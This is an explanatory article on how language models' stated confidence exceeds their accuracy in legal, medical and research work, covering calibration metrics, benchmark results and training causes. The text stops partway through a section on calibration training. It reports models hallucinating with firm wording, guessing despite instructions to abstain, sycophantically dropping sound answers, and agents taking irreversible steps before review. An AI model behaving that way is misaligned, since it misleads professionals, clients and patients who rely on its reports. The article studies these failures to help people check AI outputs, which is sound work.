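# Overconfident AI in Law, Medicine and Research: Undetected Errors and Failure to Revise

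## What is an overconfident AI system, and why does it matter in professional work?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment, using patterns learned from a vast amount of writing. Lawyers use language models to find precedents and draft arguments, doctors to list the diagnoses that could fit a patient's symptoms, and researchers to write code that analyses their data. An agent is a language model that works through many steps with tools such as search, code or laboratory software, so it may run the analysis code as well as write it. In each case a person acts on the output, or lets the agent act, and has to decide how much to check first.

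An AI system is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy. It can state its confidence as a number ("95% sure"), convey it through firm wording ("the controlling case is"), or imply it simply by answering. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three widely used chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?" (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings, Claude named an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. Researchers call such invented content hallucination. None of the quoted answers included a percentage, but giving a specific answer instead of saying "I don't know" implied more confidence than was justified.

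### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and its accuracy. When a calibrated system gives answers with 90% confidence, 90% of them are right, and the same holds at every other confidence level t: Pr(correct | confidence = t) = t. Likewise, if weather forecasts are calibrated, it rains on about three in ten of the days with a 30% forecast. A calibrated system still makes mistakes, and Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that it will be wrong 30% of the time when its confidence is 70%.

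A language model assigns a probability to each fragment of text, but these probabilities don't directly measure its confidence in an answer, because many different strings can express the same answer and the later stages of training distort the probabilities. Evaluators instead ask the model for a percentage, ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree, or train a separate estimator. The confidence figure depends on the method. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small open models from the Qwen2.5 family for their confidence both as a number from 0 to 100 and as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea". The two sets of scores barely correlated (0.13, where 1 would mean an identical ranking).

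The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its group's share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, all at 90% confidence, and 75 are right. There is only one group, so the gap and the ECE are both 15 points. If the system gives another 100 answers at 60% confidence and 65 are right, the second group's gap is 5 points and the ECE over all 200 answers is 10 points.

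The vertical bars in the formula remove the sign of each gap, so the ECE rises whether the system is overconfident, as in the first hundred answers, or underconfident, as in the second. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore uses a separate measure of overconfidence from psychology, average confidence minus accuracy, which for these 200 answers is 75% − 70%, or 5 percentage points. The ECE also depends on the number of groups the evaluator chooses. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out that when nearly all answers are right, a system can get a low ECE by stating high confidence every time.

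Accuracy and calibration are separate properties. A system that is right on 85 of 100 legal questions and 99% sure of every answer is more accurate than one that is right on 60 and 60% sure of each answer, but it is much worse calibrated. In *MSQA* (2026), a test with factual questions from many languages and cultures, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the strongest model overall but still had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 39 points.

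A well-calibrated system's confidence scores may still not help a user find its errors. Suppose two systems answer the same 100 questions and each gets 75 right. System A gives every answer 75% confidence. System B gives 95% confidence to 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and 45% to the other 40, of which 18 are right. Both have an ECE of zero. A lawyer with time to check 40 answers could check System B's low-confidence answers, which contain 22 of its 25 errors. With System A, she would have to choose 40 at random, and these would contain 10 errors on average.

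What System B has and System A lacks is discrimination, the power of a confidence signal to separate right answers from wrong ones. The common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for System A, which is pure chance, and 0.82 for System B; a perfect signal would score 1. A third measure, the Brier score, responds to both properties. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) defines it as the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. It splits into three parts:

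Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty of the task

Resolution measures how far accuracy in the different confidence groups differs from the overall accuracy. With 75 of 100 answers right, the uncertainty term is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. System A scores 0.1875 because its confidence adds no information about individual answers. System B has a resolution of 0.06, so it scores 0.1875 − 0.06 = 0.1275.

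Ghosh and colleagues found something close to System A in real models. On 842 questions, they compared the confidence the models stated in words (verbal confidence) with the agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question. Verbal confidence had the better ECE (0.037 against 0.070), but agreement among samples had twice the resolution and the better Brier score. The models were right on only 28% of the questions, and the calibrated verbal confidence stayed near that base rate. In nine of ten combinations of model and task, it never rose above 50%. Ghosh and colleagues liken this to a forecaster who always predicts the historical average. Their largest model has 7 billion parameters and is far weaker than the systems professionals now use, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over. But a model of any size can have a low ECE and poor resolution, so a vendor who quotes only a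 low ECE leaves out what a reviewer with limited time needs most, which is how well the system's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

### Three failures

A single case can show three different failures. A system reads the notes of a patient with chest pain and concludes with 95% confidence that the cause is acid reflux. If only 70% of the conclusions it gives at 95% confidence are right, it places too much confidence in its answers. An hour later, the laboratory reports a raised level of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. If the system still gives reflux at 95%, it has failed to revise its confidence, which should have fallen by the amount Bayes' rule gives. If the original notes also mentioned pain spreading to the left arm, and the system overlooked this and then approved its reasoning when asked to check its work, it has also failed to notice its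 own error.

None of these implies the others. A system might start with a sensible 70% confidence in a diagnosis and stay there whatever the lab results show. Another might respond well to every new result but never notice that it misread the notes. Changing an answer is not in itself a good sign either. A system that drops a sound diagnosis because the doctor sounds doubtful, with no new evidence, shows sycophancy rather than revision.

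Hu and colleagues distinguish such failures by sorting miscalibration into four types. In probabilistic miscalibration, a model's outputs do not match a distribution that the user has specified, as when a request for a random number from 1 to 10 returns 7 far too often. In distributional miscalibration, the outputs cover too little of the range of valid answers. A model that keeps proposing common diagnoses over other plausible ones may have this problem. In semantic miscalibration, the model's confidence in a claim does not match how likely the claim is to be correct. In metacognitive miscalibration, the system's estimate of its own competence, or of the value of an action, does not match the actual results. This estimate can affect whether the system answers, asks a question, abstains or escalates the case to a person.

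An AI system's confidence in a claim and its decision to answer can go wrong separately. Hu and colleagues apply their scheme to premature closure, in which a system settles on a diagnosis before the evidence allows it. The system may be too confident in the diagnosis, or it may have suitably low confidence but answer anyway because its training favours responsiveness. A doctor sees the same premature diagnosis either way, but the first problem calls for better confidence estimates and the second for a better policy on when to ask questions or hold back. To tell these problems apart, Hu and colleagues propose using pairs of cases, one with enough information for a diagnosis and one without, and recording both the system's confidence and its decision in each.

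Their larger thesis is that all four types share a common structure. This is open to dispute, and they raise the main objection themselves. Hallucinated facts may come from gaps in knowledge and narrow outputs from training on human preferences, in which case each failure has its own cause and remedy. They answer that remedies such as connecting the model to a database leave its confidence as unreliable as before, and that any added filter or router must itself be well calibrated. Their reply shows that the need for calibration is hard to avoid, but not that a single deficit underlies all four types. They describe the framework as diagnostic rather than causal, and the diagnosis is the useful part for a hospital or law firm.

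The calibration framework is least suited to failures of revision. Expected calibration error (ECE) is calculated from one pass over a set of answers, so it does not show how a system's confidence changes when a new document or test result arrives. To assess revision, a tester has to measure confidence before and after the new evidence and compare the change with what the evidence warrants.

In an agent, one failure can lead to another. An agent that is overconfident in an early assumption may skip checking it, base later steps on it, and then dismiss contrary results as noise. Even without this effect, small error rates compound. If an agent takes 20 steps, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, and any error spoils the result, it finishes correctly about 82% of the time. At 95% per step, it finishes correctly about 36% of the time. An agent that is as confident in its final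 result as it should be in a single step will be badly overconfident.

### What false confidence costs

Suppose a professional receives an answer and can either act on it or check it first. Let q be the chance that the answer is wrong, L the loss from acting on a wrong answer, d the chance that a check finds the error, and c the cost of the check. Acting without a check costs q × L on average. Checking first costs c, plus the loss from the errors that slip through, q × (1 − d) × L. The check pays when it brings the total down, which happens when

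q × d × L > c

or, put as a threshold on the chance of error, when q exceeds c / (d × L). Say that a faulty contract clause costs a client $10,000, that a colleague's review finds 80% of such faults, and that the review costs $600. The threshold is then 600 / 8,000, or 7.5%.

| True chance of error | Average cost, unchecked | Average cost, checked | Effect of checking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $500 | $700 | loses $200 |
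| 7.5% | $750 | $750 | none |
| 25% | $2,500 | $1,100 | saves $1,400 |

Now suppose the system states 95% confidence but is right 75% of the time. The lawyer puts the chance of error at 5%, which is below the 7.5% threshold, and skips the review. The lawyer's reasoning is sound, but the true chance of error is 25%, so skipping the review loses an average of $1,400 per answer, or $140,000 over a hundred clauses.

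Miscalibration causes this damage only when the stated and true chances of error fall on opposite sides of the threshold. If the faulty clause would cost $100,000, the threshold drops to 0.75%, and a lawyer who believed the error rate was 5% would still order the review. An underconfident system that states a 25% chance of error when the true chance is 5% also causes losses, because each needless review it prompts has a net cost of $200.

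A poor check also raises the error rate at which review becomes worthwhile. If the reviewer only skims and finds one fault in five, this threshold rises to 30%, so review is no longer worthwhile even at a true error rate of 25%. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without the scrutiny it needs, raises the threshold by lowering d, the share of faults the reviewer finds.

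Under the same assumptions, better discrimination saves money. Systems A and B above both err on 25% of their answers. With System A, the best policy is to review all 100 answers, which saves $140,000 compared with reviewing none. With System B, the firm can leave the 60 high-confidence answers unreviewed, since their 5% error rate is below the threshold, and review only the other 40, which saves $152,000.

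Medicine has had a similar rule for about half a century. The physicians Pauker and Kassirer showed that a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + r), where r is the harm of failing to treat a sick patient divided by the harm of treating a healthy one, each measured against the right choice. They also described a testing threshold, which *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains as the probability at which a doctor is indifferent between ruling a disease out and collecting more information. If "this patient has the disease" is replaced with "this answer contains an error", and "treat" with "check", the formula again gives c / (d × L).

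Pauker and Kassirer's rule requires a number for every loss, and it is hard to put one on a lost limb or a lost appeal. In *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) start instead from a probability p and compute (1 − p) / p. This is how many times worse wrongly not acting must be than wrongly acting for the two choices to be equally good. Their example is a 40-year-old woman with bacteria in her urine, no symptoms, and about a 6% chance of developing any. Antibiotics make sense only if wrongly withholding them is at least 16 times as bad as wrongly giving them, and Nixon and colleagues judge that it is not. The same calculation can help a professional decide whether to check an AI system's answer when nobody can put a number on the harm an error would cause. At a stated error chance of 5%, a check is worthwhile only if omitting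 a needed one is at least 19 times as bad as making a needless one. At a true chance of 25%, it need only be 3 times as bad. Many professionals would check in the second situation but not in the first, without needing to work out a dollar amount.

All of this depends on knowing q, and developers seldom publish what a user would need to estimate it. GPT-4's 2023 technical report included calibration curves. Hu and colleagues reviewed the technical reports of major models released after GPT-4 and found no calibration metrics in the ones they list, which include those for GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro.

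### When a system should answer at all

Abstention means declining to answer, asking for more information or passing the case to a person. A scoring rule makes the choice precise. Let a right answer earn 1 point, a wrong answer lose k points, and an abstention score 0. If p is the chance of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p) × k on average. That is more than zero only when

p > k / (1 + k)

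If the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point, the system should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. Most tests of language models have no penalty, so the threshold is zero and a guess is always worth making.

Kalai and colleagues added this scoring rule to each of 4,326 short factual questions and gave them to four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher.

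Stating the rule only supplies an incentive. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent scheme, where a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85 at a threshold of 85%, and notes that the scheme cannot ensure that the model has an accurate estimate of its chance of success. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) traces the rule to work by Chow in 1970 and separates three requirements: abstention must be an available reply, the system must apply the threshold to a probability of being right, and it must have a usable estimate of that probability.

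A model can abstain often simply because its instructions offer abstention as a reply. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by 0.8 points, when it should have increased the rate or left it unchanged. In eight other open models, some with 32 billion parameters, the change ranged from −0.6 to +4.8 points. The larger commercial models in Kalai and colleagues' test did respond to the stakes, so the flat response may be limited to smaller models. For a buyer, the results still mean that a system that often declines to answer may be following the wording of its instructions rather than its chance of being right.

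A model's decision to answer can also be inconsistent with its stated confidence when the scoring is simple. Ghosh and colleagues let their Qwen2.5 models answer or pass, with a penalty of 2 for a wrong answer, so answering was the better choice only above 67% confidence. The models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated at least 90% confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found the opposite error in Gemma 27B, an open model from Google. In a part of the test that set no threshold, the model kept answering until its estimated chance of being right fell to about 39%. By the formula, that policy is right if a wrong answer loses only 0.63 points for each point a right one gains, a ratio few patients would accept.

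In practice, abstaining also carries a penalty, since a colleague must take over the case or a deadline gets closer. If abstaining loses *a* points, the threshold falls to (*k* − *a*) / (1 + *k*). If a wrong answer loses 9 points and a referral loses 1, the system should answer when its confidence is above 80%, rather than 90%. A model's developer cannot know these penalties for every user. Hu and colleagues argue that the developer should make the confidence reliable, and that whoever builds or runs the system for a particular task must set the threshold.

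### What raises the stakes in professional work

The loss from an error varies greatly with the setting. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented acronym with an invented capacity limit for an elevator. Many errors in law, medicine and research are of the second, more harmful kind, partly because so many acts in these fields are irreversible. A claim lapses when the limitation period runs out, a surgeon cannot put back an organ, and a laboratory may have only one sample of a patient's tumour. Finding an error a week later can still keep the loss below L if the act can be undone. Only a check made beforehand can prevent the loss from an irreversible act. AI agents make the problem worse because they can take such a step themselves, by deleting the raw data or sending the filing, before anyone has read their reasoning.

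Clients and patients can rarely check the answer, because they go to a lawyer or doctor for knowledge they lack. Their own d in the checking rule is therefore close to zero, and they judge the advice by how sure it sounds. When a professional passes on a system's answer in the same firm wording, the client cannot tell whether anyone has verified it.

A single model may also serve thousands of offices. If 1,000 doctors each misjudge 5% of case types independently, about 50 of them are wrong on any given case type, and a colleague will probably spot the mistake. If all 1,000 rely on one model that misjudges 5% of case types, the average number of errors is the same, but nearly all the doctors are wrong on the same case types. A second opinion from a doctor who consults the same model is then unlikely to catch the error.

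## How overconfident are current systems, and why?

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, released AA-Omniscience in November 2025. The test measures how many facts a model can recall and how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating et al., 2025) describes the original 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in six domains, including law and health. Each question has one short, exact answer. For example, the answer to a law question about which county contained the 79-acre farm in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court decision, is Faulkner County. The models answer without search or documents, and Artificial Analysis tells them that declining to answer is better than answering wrongly.

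Another language model marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of replies with these four grades, then

Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models, and only three had a net score above 0. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth. GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the most correct answers, at 39%, but on the questions they didn't get right, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer instead of declining 81% of the time, and Grok 4 did so 64% of the time. Claude 4.1 Opus gave fewer correct answers (36%) but also fewer wrong ones, and had the best net score, 4.8.

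In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company dropped the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected faulty ones and added new ones, so scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67.

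### Knowledge and restraint

The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right and has a net score of 67, so it answers about 12% wrongly. The other 9% of its replies are partial answers or abstentions. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21% it doesn't get right, which is roughly 57% (12 / 21). Because the published figures are whole numbers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

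A hallucination rate of 57% means that a model gave wrong answers to 57% of the questions it did not get right, not to 57% of all questions. The rate describes what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, so two models with very different rates can make about the same number of errors. On the original questions, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a hallucination rate of 26% and Claude Fable 5.1 a rate of 73%. Haiku got only 16% of the questions right, so its 26% rate applied to the other 84%, which means it answered 22% of all questions wrongly. Fable 5.1 got 67% right and answered 24% of all questions wrongly.

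| Model | Question set | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | v1 | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | v1 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 (high) | v1 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | v1 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 |

The table combines published figures with figures calculated from them using the two formulas. The words in brackets are settings for how much the model reasons before answering.

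Models that answer more questions correctly are not necessarily better at declining the ones they can't answer. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 in September, its accuracy was higher than its predecessor's, 67.2% against 65.4%. But its hallucination rate, the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly instead of declining, rose from 63.6% to 72.6%, so its net score stayed level. Jackson and colleagues found something similar across models of different sizes: larger models recalled more facts but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

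Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 4%, the lowest on the current list. The rate applies only to questions it doesn't get right, so it must answer fewer than about 4% of all questions wrongly, at most a third of Claude Fable 5.2's share. It also gets fewer right than Claude Fable 5.2. Its net score is at most 64, the third-best score on the list, and with so few wrong answers, its accuracy is at most about 66%, which leaves at least a third of the questions without a full answer. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%, so a low rate can't be taken as a sign of expertise. A lawyer who can look up whatever the system declines to answer may prefer Gemini 4 Carbon, while one who checks every answer anyway may get more from Claude Fable 5.2.

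A model can have a high hallucination rate and still judge its chances accurately. Because a wrong answer loses one point, answering is worthwhile whenever the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. A calibrated model could answer 30 questions at 60% confidence and get about 12 wrong. Claude Fable 5.2's 12 wrong answers per hundred could come from gambles like these or from 12 false beliefs held at 99% confidence. AA-Omniscience doesn't record confidence, so it can't distinguish the two. In either case, the user sees an answer with no warning from a model that had been told to admit when it didn't know.

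There is less evidence for law and health. When the benchmark launched, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law and Grok 4 in health, and three developers each had the best model in at least one domain. Artificial Analysis now publishes the domain results as a chart that colours each model relative to the best and worst in that domain, which is enough to rank models for legal work but not to compare a model's legal knowledge with its medical knowledge. A law firm can't easily fill this gap by running the published questions itself, since Jackson and colleagues warned that the 600 they released were too few for reliable results in a single domain. The questions are also all in English, and many are drawn from American and British sources. A system that can search a legal database will do better than this test of its memory suggests.

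### Hard questions and easy ones

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* compared the stated confidence of 11 models from 2024 and 2025 with their accuracy. The study's analysis plan was registered in advance, which limits the scope for picking flattering results. Five of the models were reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The questions came from six sets, including science trivia, SAT reading passages and logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but only 79% of their answers were right, an overconfidence of 9 percentage points.

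This average conceals large errors in both directions.

| Model | Logic puzzles: accuracy | Logic puzzles: confidence | Reading passages: accuracy | Reading passages: confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 86% | 93% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45% | 71% | 99% | 83% |
| o3 | 97% | 82% | 98% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 98% | 99% | 93% |

GPT-4o was overconfident by 50 points on the logic puzzles and underconfident by 14 on the reading passages. Both sets were easy for o3, and it was underconfident on both. Psychologists call this pattern of overconfidence on hard tasks and underconfidence on easy ones the hard-easy effect, and have documented it in people since the 1970s.

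The puzzles and the passages differ in more than difficulty, however, so the researchers built a further test, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. The model learns a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. It guesses the age at death and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the true probability. For a guess of *k* years and a margin of *r*, it is

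P = Σ S_i × q_i, summed over the ages i from k − r to k + r

where S_i is the chance that someone of that sex and age survives to age *i*, and q_i is the chance of dying at age *i* after getting there. No guess can do well with a margin of one year, and almost any sensible guess will do for an 80-year-old with a margin of 20. The models' confidence did fall as the margin narrowed, but by too little. With the 20-year margin they stated 80.5% on average when the true figure was 92.0%. With the one-year margin they stated 34.2% when it was 9.6%.

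Part of this pattern would appear in any system whose confidence tracks its accuracy imperfectly. Suppose a system's confidence is always 40% plus half its true accuracy. It will be underconfident on questions it gets right 95% of the time, stating 87.5%, and overconfident on questions it gets right 30% of the time, stating 55%. Both errors occur because its confidence moves only half as far as its accuracy. This is a problem for professional work because people are most likely to want a second opinion on difficult cases, where the stated confidence is most inflated.

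The reasoning models did much better on LifeEval. Their average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.037, against 0.150 for the other six, and their confidence followed the true probability closely (a correlation of 0.94, against 0.48). This may be partly because they remembered the life tables. An automated check found strong signs that DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had used figures from the tables in about 71% of their answers. The hard-easy effect remained after excluding every answer with any sign of such use, although this left fewer than 50 answers for each of three reasoning models. Another limit is that the results exclude 54 replies in which a model signalled doubt with words such as "maybe".

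Developers have since replaced all 11 models. Reasoning is now standard, which should help, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's ECE of 39 points on the multilingual MSQA test is larger than most of the errors in this older study. Newer models answer the old questions more accurately, and users then ask them harder ones.

### Medical questions

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on multiple-choice questions like those medical students answer, 100 from each of 20 specialties. Each model first answered and explained its choice, then in a second step rated the proposed answer from 0 ("definitely uncertain") to 100 ("definitely certain").

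| Model | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 ranked second for accuracy and fifth for calibration. A hospital that chose it over Claude Sonnet 4.5 on accuracy alone would get two more correct answers per hundred, but the calibration error would be 50% larger. GPT-4o, which many clinical experiments have used, had the largest calibration error.

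Calibration differed more between specialties than between models. Averaged over the six models, the ECE was 0.041 for skin disease and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were systematically overconfident. Boie and colleagues suggest that dermatology may have clearer right answers and more training text, but they didn't control for difficulty. Social and preventive medicine also had the lowest accuracy, so the hard-easy effect could explain much of the difference.

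Small samples also inflate the ECE, because chance gaps between confidence and accuracy add to it. If a perfectly calibrated model gave 90% confidence to each of 100 questions, its accuracy would differ from 90% by about 2.4 points on average. Some of the 0.041 for skin disease is probably this kind of noise, so the threefold ratio between the best and worst specialties is uncertain. The worst specialty's 0.141 is too large for chance to explain. If all of that gap is overconfidence, at least 14% of the answers in that specialty must be wrong, since confidence can't exceed 100%.

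These are multiple-choice exam questions that include all the relevant facts. A real patient's notes often leave out something important, which makes it harder to judge how likely an answer is to be correct.

### Stated confidence and token probability

Tokens are the words or pieces of words that a language model predicts. At each step, the model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into token probabilities, which add up to 1. Suppose a model has to choose among five options and has just written "The correct answer is:". It might give 55% to the token "B", 30% to "D" and the remaining 15% to everything else. The model will probably answer "B", and the user won't see that "D" was also fairly likely.

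If the user also asks for a confidence figure, the model generates it one token at a time, like any other text. A reply of "95" means that "95" was a likely continuation. It need not match the 55% probability that the model assigned to its answer letter.

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compared stated confidence with token probability in nine models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and open models from Meta, Microsoft and Google. The models answered 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Their typical stated confidence ranged from 90 for Llama 3.1-70b to 100 for GPT-3.5, which answered only 60% of the questions correctly. In most of the models, stated confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC between about 0.5 and 0.7.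 Token probability did better in every model, with an AUROC ranging from 0.71 for the small Phi-3-Mini to 0.87 for GPT-4o.

The difference would save a reviewer time. GPT-4o makes about 11 errors in 100 of these questions. With the best cut-off on token probability, a doctor would review 28 of the 100 answers and find nearly 10 of the errors among them. With the best cut-off on stated confidence, she would review 38 answers and find about 8. (Bentegeac and colleagues chose the cut-offs on the same questions they used to measure the results, so both signals would do somewhat worse on new ones.)

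Token probability separates right answers from wrong ones well here, but it is inflated. The best cut-off for GPT-4o was so high that it rounds to 100%, and answers below it were right only 66% of the time. A token probability of 98% falls below that cut-off, so a doctor who took it at face value would be badly misled. Token probability is useful for ranking answers, but someone has to check it against known results before treating it as the chance that an answer is right.

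*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, by contrast, seems to favor stated confidence. In the three models for which it had both signals, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1, stated confidence usually had a slightly lower ECE than token probability. One reason is that it measured calibration, and token probability's advantage in calibration was less consistent in the medical study too. Another is that its models wrote out their reasoning before they answered. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the token "C" is almost certain to follow, even if the reasoning was weak. The token probability then measures whether the answer agrees with the reasoning.

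This is a serious limit, because the strongest current systems are reasoning models. Bentegeac and colleagues also had to leave out Claude and Gemini, because their developers did not give users access to token probabilities at the time. The method works best when the whole answer is a single letter, which is never true of a legal memorandum. For longer answers, an evaluator can still sample several replies and check how far they agree, but this takes several times as much computation.

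### How training produces overconfidence

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Writers mostly publish what they know, or think they know. A sentence that begins "The court gave judgment on" nearly always continues with a date rather than an admission that the writer doesn't know it. A model that learns to continue such sentences will supply a date whether or not its training text contained the right one.

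*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, 2025) shows that this stage of training leads to some errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. The proof uses the model to judge statements, counting a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above a cut-off. If the model rarely wrote falsehoods, this test would be accurate. But for arbitrary facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, no test can tell a true date from a false one unless the date was in the training text often enough to learn. So the model must sometimes write falsehoods. The proof also gives a rough minimum error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

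The result explains why a model that is fairly well calibrated after this first stage makes errors. It doesn't show that the model is overconfident in those errors, and OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4 suggest that it isn't. On a set of multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.007 after the first stage, which is almost perfect, but something in the later training made its calibration worse, raising the ECE to 0.074.

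A model can write overconfident text even when its probabilities are sound. If it assigns 30% to one date and smaller shares to many others, it may state the 30% date in a flat declarative sentence, because that is how dates appear in its training text. The reader sees only that sentence, not the probabilities behind it. Bentegeac and colleagues mention a related explanation for inflated confidence figures, that people often write phrases such as "100% sure" loosely. Models also tend to state confidence in multiples of 5, as people do, which fits the idea that they imitate human phrasing, but neither study tested this by changing the training text.

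The second cause is grading, since a test with no penalty for wrong answers always rewards guessing. Kalai et al. examined ten influential tests and found that nearly all gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers compare their models on such tests and choose the training methods that raise the scores. Many also train models with rewards of the same form, where a program scores the final answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

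The incentive follows from arithmetic, but it is harder to say how much of the overconfidence in commercial models comes from it, since outsiders can't retrain GPT-5 under a different scheme and compare. GPT-5's behaviour is consistent with the incentive, as it guessed on most of the AA-Omniscience questions it couldn't answer, although its instructions discouraged guessing. The best evidence comes from training experiments on smaller models, in which researchers change only the reward.

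Some test-makers have begun to change the incentive, but a new scoring rule can penalize a model for improving. Artificial Analysis's overall index of model ability gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and avoidance of hallucination a weight of 5%. Suppose Claude Fable 5.2, which gets 79 of every 100 questions right and 12 wrong, correctly answered one more question instead of abstaining. Its accuracy would rise by a point, which adds 0.10 to the index. But its 12 errors would be out of 20 missed questions instead of 21, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, which subtracts 0.14. Its index score would therefore fall even though it made no new errors, a flaw the net score doesn't have.

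The third cause is human preference. After the first stage, developers commonly show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters tend to choose "The diagnosis is appendicitis" over "This is probably appendicitis, but I can't rule out an ovarian cyst", the reward model will learn to give firm wording higher scores, and the language model will learn to use it.

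*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* raises this only as a possibility, but two other studies looked for it directly. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), examined the human choices that developers use for training and found a bias against answers that express uncertainty. Leng, Huang and colleagues, in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2025), found that reward models favoured answers with high stated confidence regardless of their quality. Together, the two studies support each step of the explanation, at least for the public data and open models they examined, but they don't show how large the effect is in a commercial product. The drop in GPT-4's calibration doesn't show this either, because the model's later training combined several methods and OpenAI did not report how each affected calibration.

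If grading and preference cause much of the overconfidence, developers can reduce it by changing what they reward. Errors from missing facts will remain, but a model could learn to be less confident in those answers.

### Training for calibrated confidence

Damani and colleagues tried this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). Their model works through a problem, gives an answer and then states its confidence *q* as a number between 0 and 1. The reward is

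Reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The part subtracted is the Brier score of that single answer. If the answer has a true chance *p* of being right, the average reward works out to p² − (q − p)². The model does best when it states q = p, because any other figure makes the second term larger. And since p² grows with *p*, it also does best to give the answer most likely to be right. It gains nothing from choosing an answer that is surely wrong and saying so.

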